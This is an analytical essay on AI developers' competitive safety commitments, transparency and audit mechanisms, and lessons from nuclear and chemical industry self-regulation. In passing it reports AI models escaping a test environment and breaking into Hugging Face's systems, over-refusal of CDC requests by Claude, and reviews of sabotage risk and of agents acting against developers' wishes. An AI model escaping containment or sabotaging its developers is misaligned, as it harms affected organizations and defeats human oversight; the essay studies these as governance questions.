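It is harder to show that Anthropic's refusal made anyone safer. Anthropic kept Claude out of uses it considered dangerous, but the Pentagon still had other suppliers, so those uses may have gone ahead anyway. The dispute made the two limits widely known, which may be why OpenAI felt it had to claim them too.

Google also turned down some military work. According to Tom's Hardware, it withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Google gave up only the chance of a share of that money. But it got little public credit, because the decision didn't become known until April, on the day it extended Gemini to classified networks. The adoption rule would not predict a hidden refusal with so little reward, so the reviewers' convictions,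 or concern about staff, probably mattered. The withdrawal also shows that a company can continue a practice after dropping its written pledge.

### Clauses that let safeguards fall

A similar sequence took place in the safety frameworks, starting with the exception in Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which let the company lower its safeguards if a rival's dangerous model lacked them. Google DeepMind wrote in a revised framework in February 2025, published the same day Google dropped its weapons pledge, that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a clause that applied if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

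OpenAI attached four conditions. It had to confirm that the rival had done this, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's clause was vaguer and had no comparable list.

All three clauses rest on the idea of *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can get the same help from an unguarded rival, a filter on ChatGPT prevents less harm, though it may still prevent some. If 80% of would-be attackers switched to the rival's model and the rest gave up because they didn't know about it or couldn't run it, OpenAI's filter would still stop one attacker in five. As with gpt-oss, many small increases in danger can also add up.

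Anthropic, normally the more cautious company, added its clause first, so the idea may have spread from there. But there is no direct evidence of copying, and each company could have worked out the argument for itself. DeepSeek's release of R1, between the first clause and the other two, also made it easier to imagine a rival without safeguards.

No company is known to have lowered a safeguard under one of these clauses. Anthropic replaced its clause in February 2026, in the same rewrite that removed its promise to pause. Semafor quotes an executive who explained the removal by saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI tightened its safeguards in 2026 after its own accidents, even though some rivals had weaker ones.

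### Falling and rising with rivals

Anthropic's current promises work in the other direction, because they require the company to strengthen its safeguards if its competitors do. Whether this works better than a clause that lowers safeguards depends on what a company does when it can't tell how careful its rivals are.

In the earlier example, a company has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of being careful. With a falling clause, the company starts with strict safeguards and relaxes them if it finds a careless rival. With a rising clause, it starts with weaker safeguards and tightens them once it has confirmed that every rival is careful.

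| What the company can find out | Strict safeguards under a falling clause | Strict safeguards under a rising clause |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about every rival | 41% (0.8⁴) | 41% (0.8⁴) |
| Each rival's conduct half the time | 66% (0.9⁴) | 3% (0.4⁴) |

With full information, the two clauses give the same result. When information is poor, the company with the falling clause usually stays strict, while the one with the rising clause almost never becomes strict. On these figures, OpenAI's clause looks safer than Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals once all of them can make a strong safety argument.

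But the calculation assumes that the company looks for evidence honestly. A company under commercial pressure gains from finding that a rival is careless, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has confirmed this. Under a rising clause, a company can avoid extra work by remaining unconvinced by the evidence.

Anthropic's weaker promise, to try to match a better safeguard at similar cost, applies even if only one rival has such a safeguard. If three rivals have poor filters and the fourth has an excellent one, the excellent filter becomes the standard to match. A clause that lets a company loosen its safeguards when a rival does can instead make the worst of the four filters the standard.

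The clauses may also change how rivals behave. A developer thinking of dropping an unpopular filter to win customers will expect to win fewer if it thinks OpenAI will loosen its own filter in response. Shops' promises to match competitors' prices can discourage price cuts for the same reason. However, if the threat doesn't deter the rival and OpenAI carries it out, the public is left with two weaker filters. A promise to match improvements avoids this risk. The rival can expect Anthropic to take on some of the same burden, so it loses less by going first.

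### Rules that needed changing

Some of the limits companies dropped were poor ones. Taken literally, OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" could have stopped it from helping DARPA secure software that hospitals and power companies use. The Intercept also found in 2023 that OpenAI wouldn't say whether it would enforce the ban. Meta's rule was even weaker in practice, because researchers in China ignored the license and used Llama anyway, so the rule only kept it from contractors who followed the license.

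Filters can also be too broad for a particular customer. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to stop these refusals. This exception was sensible because a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and it was not a response to competition.

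The rule that replaces an old restriction is usually more informative than the removal itself. OpenAI kept an explicit ban on developing or using weapons in 2024, while Google replaced its ban in 2025 with a weighing of risks and benefits that outsiders can't check. Anthropic allowed a wide range of military work but kept specific prohibitions where it thought Claude was unreliable or the law was out of date. When it narrowed its security rule on insiders, it at least explained which attackers it no longer expected to stop.

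Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about military risks, warned in 2024 that OpenAI's new policy emphasized legality over safety. Two years later, the Pentagon was asking every AI company to make legality the only limit. That standard works well where lawmakers have already considered what AI can do. But when Google signed its agreement, Congress was still far from passing rules on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the two areas where Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions.

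## Making hidden practices visible to customers, rivals and the public

If a safety practice is hidden, customers can't reward the developer for it and rivals can't match it. But a developer that published everything would show attackers how to get past its defenses and give competitors much of its research. The tools for making practices visible therefore limit who sees the evidence or how much of it they may publish. Visibility won't spread a practice that nobody would reward, such as the most expensive security, so these tools matter most where customers, recruits or officials already care. The table lists the tools from weakest to strongest.

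| Tool | Who sees the evidence | What the public gets | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | The company | Whatever the company chooses | Pick the most flattering measure |
| Public rating | Raters, mostly from public documents | Grades and reasons | Improve the paperwork |
| Report required by law | The company; officials see some of it | A framework and a report on each model | Promise little and redact a lot |
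| Outside review of a company's report | Reviewers, often from an unredacted draft | A judgment of the company's argument | Leave evidence out of the draft |
| Evaluators inside the company | Evaluators, with access close to an employee's | The evaluators' findings, minus redactions | Restrict access, or choose lenient evaluators |

### Company statements and public ratings

A company that reports on itself can choose what to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses internal data to show that AI is already speeding up the company's research. It reports an eightfold rise in the code each engineer produces, which Anthropic warned overstates the gain in productivity. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a more modest public statement from August 2026, that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2." Both figures can be right,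 because eight times as much code doesn't bring eight times as much progress. A company can therefore quote whichever figure makes it look more advanced or safer, depending on the impression it wants to give.

Anthropic has also published unflattering facts about its oversight, such as gaps in its internal monitoring. These admissions are more believable than self-praise, though outsiders can't tell which weaknesses a company has left out. Disclosures are more useful when rivals report the same measure, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do for pretraining loss.

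The Future of Life Institute publishes an index that compares AI companies. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic scored 2.67 out of 4.3, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08, while the other five scored between 0.98 and 1.17. The institute also campaigns, and one of its indicators was whether a company had endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so the grades partly reflect its own views.

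The latest edition, from mid-2026, is hard to compare with the December one. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but it may have improved very little, because only 0.07 points separated those places in December. Google DeepMind kept its C+ for risk assessment, while Anthropic and OpenAI fell from B to C+. Their testing may not have become worse, because the reviewers use their own judgment and may expect more as models become more dangerous.

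### What the law requires

Disclosure laws limit a company's choice about what to reveal. The three main sets of rules differ in how much companies must disclose to the public and how much only to officials.

| Rules | What the public gets | What officials get | Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 53 | Frameworks and a report on each new frontier model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
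| New York's RAISE Act | Frameworks and model reports | Incident reports, which go to a new state office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where officials or the public need them | Full frameworks and model reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Companies can decline to sign the EU code, as Meta did, but they are still subject to fines under the AI Act. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a fine of $1 million is 0.002% of revenue, while a fine of 3% of revenue is $1.5 billion.

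California's law lets a developer redact a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years, so a court could later compare the two versions. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. That protection may be the law's most useful provision for exposing hidden practices, because employees already know things that outsiders could learn only through an inspection.

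A developer can comply with these laws by publishing a vague framework and a report that describes its weakest point only in general terms. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2025 that companies still fell short of the European code on basics such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds. They also noted that China's binding rules on content labels and incident reports made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators.

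### Reviewing the company's own argument

An outside reviewer can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what was being withheld from the public. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report when METR (2026) reviewed its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

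Reviewers sometimes find a developer's evidence inadequate. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the section on the dangers of automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions.

The clearest benefit came with the August report. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, was less confident than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

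The public wording was literally accurate, but it left out how close Anthropic was to one of its own thresholds. That threshold is an AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress, which Cotra (2026) calls "dramatic acceleration" in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A rater who read only the public version couldn't have known that the company was unsure whether it had crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

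This kind of review still depends on the company's choice of topic and evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, and that METR did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR conducted its own investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR passage that also lists scores for unreleased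 models and forecasts for a future one, and calls the access "unprecedented". But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

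Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the figure was lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI's contribution accounted for about 80% of it. If the causes simply add up, then without AI's help progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Readers can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

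Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because the information could accelerate other developers. This is a fair safety argument, since faster rivals would make the race more dangerous, but a company protecting its profits would give the same reason, and the public has no way to tell the two motives apart.

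In return, METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report, which would let officials examine the evidence without giving it to OpenAI or Google.

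Outsiders learned something from even the redacted assessment that they couldn't have learned from models on sale. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to maintain that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could suggest that explanation. Some experts had greatly underestimated the speedup. He reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

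An earlier exercise had involved much less redaction. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the four companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it notes. The exercise examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Information about that reveals less about how to build a better model than data on the pace of research does. Developers may therefore accept openness about dangerous behavior sooner than the openness about their rate of progress that an agreement to slow down would need.

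### Evaluators who stay

Anthropic announced its plan for embedded evaluators on October 15, two weeks before METR finished the assessment, so METR did most of that work under the older arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

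Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see this information and publish reasoned conclusions from it. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risk, and is talking to Hugging Face and others.

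Anthropic requires evaluators to be expert and independent. It defines independent as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. A firm of Accenture's size could survive losing the partnership, but its consultants have a reason to want Claude to look safe.

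Rivals can easily copy the label "embedded evaluator", since nobody has defined how much access it requires. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also let customers compare developers, which they can't do if each evaluator asks different questions under different restrictions. Developers also differ in how freely they let evaluators publish. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai with letting outside evaluators publish results uncensored, which METR could not do at Anthropic. Z.ai probably had less to hide, because it releases the weights of its main models.

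### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, extended the promise of outside checks to all six companies that signed it. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the accord means AI. Mascellino gives more detail on the accord's four layers of control. The internal controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from breaking into other systems. The internal team and the outside auditor should each check that these controls work, and the board committee should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

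The reports therefore go to the board. None of the four layers requires publication, and neither customers nor rivals have a right to see the auditor's findings. The accord also contains no penalties. President Trump expected competition to enforce it, predicting that the companies are "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But Google can't police OpenAI's controls if it never sees the audit. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may learn something about each other's methods there.

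The accord originally had no dates, but on December 3 the White House published deadlines it had agreed on with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
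| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Only the roadmap calls for an announcement. A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the audit itself has no completion deadline. The auditor may also arrive a month before the company has the standards it will be audited against. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so the deadline could change more at Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. But Gan's race model gives reason to doubt that such checks would slow development.

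### Auditors whom the audited company pays

A developer that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that external reviewers were not truly independent, and urged Google DeepMind not to select and pay its evaluators in a way that could bias them.

A favorable audit is much less informative when the auditor is lenient. Suppose half of all developers have controls that work. A strict auditor passes 90% of developers with working controls and 20% of those with faulty ones, so a developer that passes has an 82% chance of having working controls. A lenient auditor passes 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, so a pass raises the chance only from 50% to 58%. Customers who understood this would give a developer little credit for passing a lenient audit,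 so careful developers would also gain from a stricter auditor.

There is good evidence from outside AI that changing how auditors are paid helps. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the test group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

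The signatories could copy this by paying into a shared fund and letting whoever runs it assign their auditors. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch might run the fund, but the three companies would then control it together. Far fewer people can audit a frontier developer than can measure smoke, so choosing auditors at random also may not be practical yet.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the other companies that have given it access and tokens. Even without a fee, an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return next year has some reason to stay on good terms with it. METR still criticized Anthropic in May and November, which suggests that this incentive has not silenced it. A legal right of access would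 remove the concern, at least for evaluators that the law covered.

### Whether companies change what they do

Companies respond to ratings, but the clearest responses have required little effort. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with greater transparency for completing its survey, and with sharing more about their whistleblowing policies. Sixteen of the survey's questions were about whistleblowing, and completing the survey was also one of the 35 indicators used in the ratings.

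The five companies that returned the survey all ranked above the three that didn't. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but part of the difference may also be that the survey let companies document practices that reviewers might otherwise have missed. For the second edition in a row, no company scored above a D on plans for controlling much more capable AI, where a better grade would take years of research.

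Outside review seems to have affected what Anthropic says. In August, it told the public that the speedup was less than twofold. In its November stock market filing, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic had already met the threshold. METR had just spent eleven weeks with the figures, which may partly explain the new wording. Faster models and securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors, may also have contributed.

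Expensive decisions prompted by a review are harder to find. Anthropic announced its six-week delay to pretraining less than four weeks after METR published its assessment, but Amodei gave other reasons for the delay. METR's finding may have made the delay easier to justify, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

A stronger measure also gives companies more reason to improve only what is measured. METR's estimate is based largely on tasks with clear answers, and Lorica doubts how well it applies to messier work. If a law limited how fast that score could rise, a developer could hold back on the benchmarks and keep improving its models in other ways. Similarly, a company can meet the accord's deadlines by hiring an auditor on time but give it little to examine.

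Embedded evaluators who can choose what to look at are harder to satisfy this way. No rating or required report would have covered the warning signs that one of OpenAI's teams saw weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator working near that team might have heard about them and could have pressed the company to investigate, but the public would have learned of them only if the evaluator's contract allowed publication.

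## When one company's accident harms them all: nuclear power, chemicals and AI

Ratings, audits and embedded evaluators help outsiders tell a careful developer from a careless one. When outsiders can't tell them apart, an accident at the careless developer also hurts the careful one, so the careful one has a reason to make its rivals safer. American nuclear utilities and chemical companies were both in this position in the 1980s. The utilities set up strict inspections of one another's plants, while the chemical companies adopted a code that nobody enforced for most of its first decade.

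### How the harm spreads

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) compares an industry's reputation to a shared fishery, which one reckless user can damage for everyone. Customers who can't judge individual companies may avoid all of them. After contaminated spinach made people ill, shoppers bought less salad of every kind. Officials may also find it easier to treat an industry as a whole. When the US government couldn't establish which chemical companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the cleanup.

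Investors seem to expect one company's mistake to hurt its rivals. Barnett and King cite research in which a recall by one drug company lowered the combined value of 50 rivals' shares by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company that issued the recall.

Shared harm doesn't automatically make companies careful. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of an accident in a given year. An accident costs the company responsible $10 million and each of the others $3 million. A company can halve its chance of an accident with a precaution that costs $1 million a year.

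A company would save only $0.5 million by taking the precaution alone, less than it costs, so it doesn't. If all five take it, each saves $1.1 million and comes out slightly ahead. But each would do better still by leaving the precaution to the other four, since it would then save $0.6 million and pay nothing. An agreement to take the precaution therefore needs a way to check that all five comply and a way to punish any that don't.

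### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants. They had good reason to fear another accident anywhere in the country. According to Barnett and King, public concern lasted so long that regulators had still not approved a new American nuclear plant in 2008. INPO's founding chairman said of the companies licensed to run reactors that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth study of INPO, echoes his remark.

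The utilities also had money at stake in each other's plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the government's inspectors, argues that Three Mile Island made the owners realize they were insuring one another.

Membership in INPO is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, put the membership at 26 utilities, whose dues pay for its work. INPO's teams visit each plant periodically, and INPO monitors the plant's operating data between visits. According to a presentation that CSIS published, the teams include staff from other utilities, the reports are confidential, and a plant's rating affects its insurance premium and coverage. If a plant doesn't fix its faults, INPO can take the matter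 to the company's board, and INPO's pressure can lead to new executives or even a shutdown.

Chief executives also have to answer questions from their peers about their decisions, results and plans to improve, according to an NRG Energy executive in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). A confidential rating can therefore still embarrass the people who run a plant.

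Fear of a shared disaster was enough to create INPO, but INPO didn't have this authority from the start. According to the CSIS presentation, some members challenged its authority during its first five years, until a review by senior executives strengthened it.

INPO also has a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Nuclear Regulation*, a 1991 GAO report, notes that INPO has no legal power over the utilities, and that the NRC could see INPO's evaluations but did not rely on them in place of its own inspections. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment. The NRC then carried out its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Utilities knew that ignoring INPO could lead to the same result.

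An industry's own inspectors can be more thorough than its regulator. In Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

Nuclear plants have improved greatly since INPO's early years. A typical plant produced 63% of its possible output in the 1980s, according to the CSIS presentation, while Ellis's figures show a median of about 91% from 2007 to 2014 on a similar measure. Camacho notes that the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. But it is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government tightened its own rules at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements against nuclear plants and emphasizes the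 stricter enforcement that followed the accident, and Ellis himself described self-regulation as "not sufficient".

Safety was also more profitable in nuclear power than it is in some other industries. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Research at MIT in 1998 found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A utility that followed INPO's advice could therefore earn more even if no other plant had an accident. Strict security for model weights brings an AI developer little such benefit.

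### Chemicals after Bhopal

On December 3, 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The American chemical industry's already poor reputation got worse. The share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's polls also showed that most people didn't distinguish between one chemical company and another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched a program called Responsible Care and required its members to join.

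Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. It required effort rather than specific results. The pollution code, for instance, required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

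To test whether the program worked, King and Lenox collected government data on toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. In 1990, 130 of these companies were members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when Responsible Care began, and they didn't clean up any faster. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reducing emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by about 2. In one version of the analysis, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the program failed to speed up members' cleanup is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed it down.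 Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier.

King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies joined so that, if they had an accident, they could point to the program as evidence that they had followed accepted practice. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a wider comparison, made with Jennifer Nash, of four trade-association programs and more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier companies tended to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner ones tended to join another. The programs that avoided attracting the worst polluters had a history of expelling members that didn't comply. Four programs are too few to prove that expulsion made the difference, but the explanation makes sense, because a careless company has little to gain from joining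 a program that will soon expel it.

Barnett and King asked instead whether Responsible Care protected the industry from its members' accidents. They found 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal. They measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days, compared with what the wider market would predict. The sample included 735 companies.

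| Period | Average fall in the share prices of other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

The company responsible for an average accident lost about 1.4% of its value over the whole period. Suppose five chemical companies were worth $10 billion each in the late 1980s. An accident at one would cost it $140 million and the other four a combined $440 million, so companies that had done nothing wrong would bear most of the loss. The first figure in the table is the least certain, because only 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal.

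Barnett and King tested whether the later fall in shared harm came from people forgetting Bhopal, and found no significant effect of the time that had passed. They found that an accident at a member company hurt other companies less once the program existed. But members had no more protection than non-members when another company had the accident, so the program benefited every company in the industry, including those that contributed nothing to it.

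The studies suggest that Responsible Care repaired the industry's reputation without making its members cut pollution any faster. Barnett and King think the reputation recovered because companies communicated better. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, spoke to local officials and helped each other respond to accidents. King and Lenox point out that a trade association, unlike a fishermen's union that has to protect the fish, can protect its members by changing what people think of them. Neither study measured whether accidents became rarer, so the program may have had benefits they missed.

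The industry eventually toughened Responsible Care. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security program now included third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports that a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the program. If so, independent researchers with public data on every plant helped improve the program when pressure between members had not.

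### The conditions that made the difference

King and Lenox argue that INPO succeeded more than Responsible Care because it had fewer members, its members competed less with each other, and a regulator backed it. INPO also had inspections and penalties, which the early Responsible Care program lacked. The table compares both programs with the AI industry.

| Condition | Nuclear power (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care in the 1990s) | AI in late 2026 |
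|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Expert teams visit every plant | Companies graded themselves | Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Penalties | Pressure from peers and boards, higher premiums | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | None that developers impose on each other |
| Number of companies | 26 | About 180 | About six large American developers, plus Chinese rivals |
| Rivalry | Low | High, though many members were also each other's customers | Intense |
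| Regulator in reserve | Can shut down a plant | Didn't enforce the codes | State fines and voluntary federal reviews |

Comparing two industries isn't enough to establish which of these conditions matters most. Lenox and Nash's comparison suggests that penalties do, but companies can agree on penalties more easily when they aren't competing for customers. For most of INPO's early history, a utility sold electricity in its own area at prices that officials approved, so it could lend its engineers to another utility without helping a competitor.

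### Whether AI developers share a reputation

According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations write codes like Responsible Care when the public thinks an industry is unsafe or lacks self-control. AI developers had reason to worry about that perception in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the other large developers reported incidents too. Lawmakers responded with a "kill switch" bill, and in September the White House asked six companies to accept the same controls. Officials were treating the developers as a group, much as the government had treated the chemical companies.

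The developers partly accepted this. Axios reported in August that all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing" and backed the Pacing the Frontier letter. Amodei passed up an obvious chance to blame OpenAI and instead urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Union Carbide's chairman had made a similar appeal after Bhopal, saying "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue". A company that has just had an accident gains by spreading the blame, so the appeal is more convincing from a rival. But Amodei also stood to gain, because describing the accident as everyone's problem helped his case for laws that would apply to the whole industry.

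It is harder to tell whether the break-in cost OpenAI's rivals any money. Barnett and King's method wouldn't have worked well in July, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded, and Google and Meta sell so much else that a loss of confidence in AI might barely affect their share prices. Investors still put huge sums into Anthropic in November, so the summer's incidents evidently didn't deter them, though they might have paid more if the incidents hadn't happened. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could use the method to study the next accident at a rival.

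### Profiting from a rival's accident

An accident can also help a company's rivals if customers can tell the companies apart. Suppose two developers each have revenue of $100 million, and one has an accident. If 3% of each company's customers stop using AI, the rival's revenue falls to $97 million. If just over 3% of the first company's remaining customers then switch to the rival, it makes up the loss. If 10% switch, the rival's revenue rises to $106.7 million, and it has no commercial reason to help the first company avoid another accident.

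Anthropic's reputation for caution gives it more to gain from such comparisons than most developers have, and its August claim that it didn't need to pause invited one. Axios also distinguished between the two companies' incidents, reporting that OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment, whereas someone had accidentally given Anthropic's models internet access. That difference matters to engineers, who need to know what to fix, and to a company that wants to look safer than its rival, but it matters less to the organizations whose systems the models entered.

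By mid-August, OpenAI had also recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior safety figures, according to Axios. Departures like these may have several causes, but they give rivals that recruit on their safety record a chance to hire.

*No News Is Good News*, a study of oil spills, found that the media were far more likely to report accidents at companies with a better record of social responsibility, and that the coverage was no more favorable to them. If AI is similar, an accident at Anthropic would attract more attention than the same accident at a developer not known for safety. Anthropic would then have more reason both to prevent accidents and to keep quiet about them.

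Whether an accident mostly harms a developer's competitors or mostly sends them customers probably depends on how serious it is. After a small accident, most customers still want AI and may switch to another developer. After a catastrophe, governments might restrict every developer, as Germany did with its nuclear plants after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Developers that expect only small accidents therefore have little reason to police each other, even if a large one would ruin them all.

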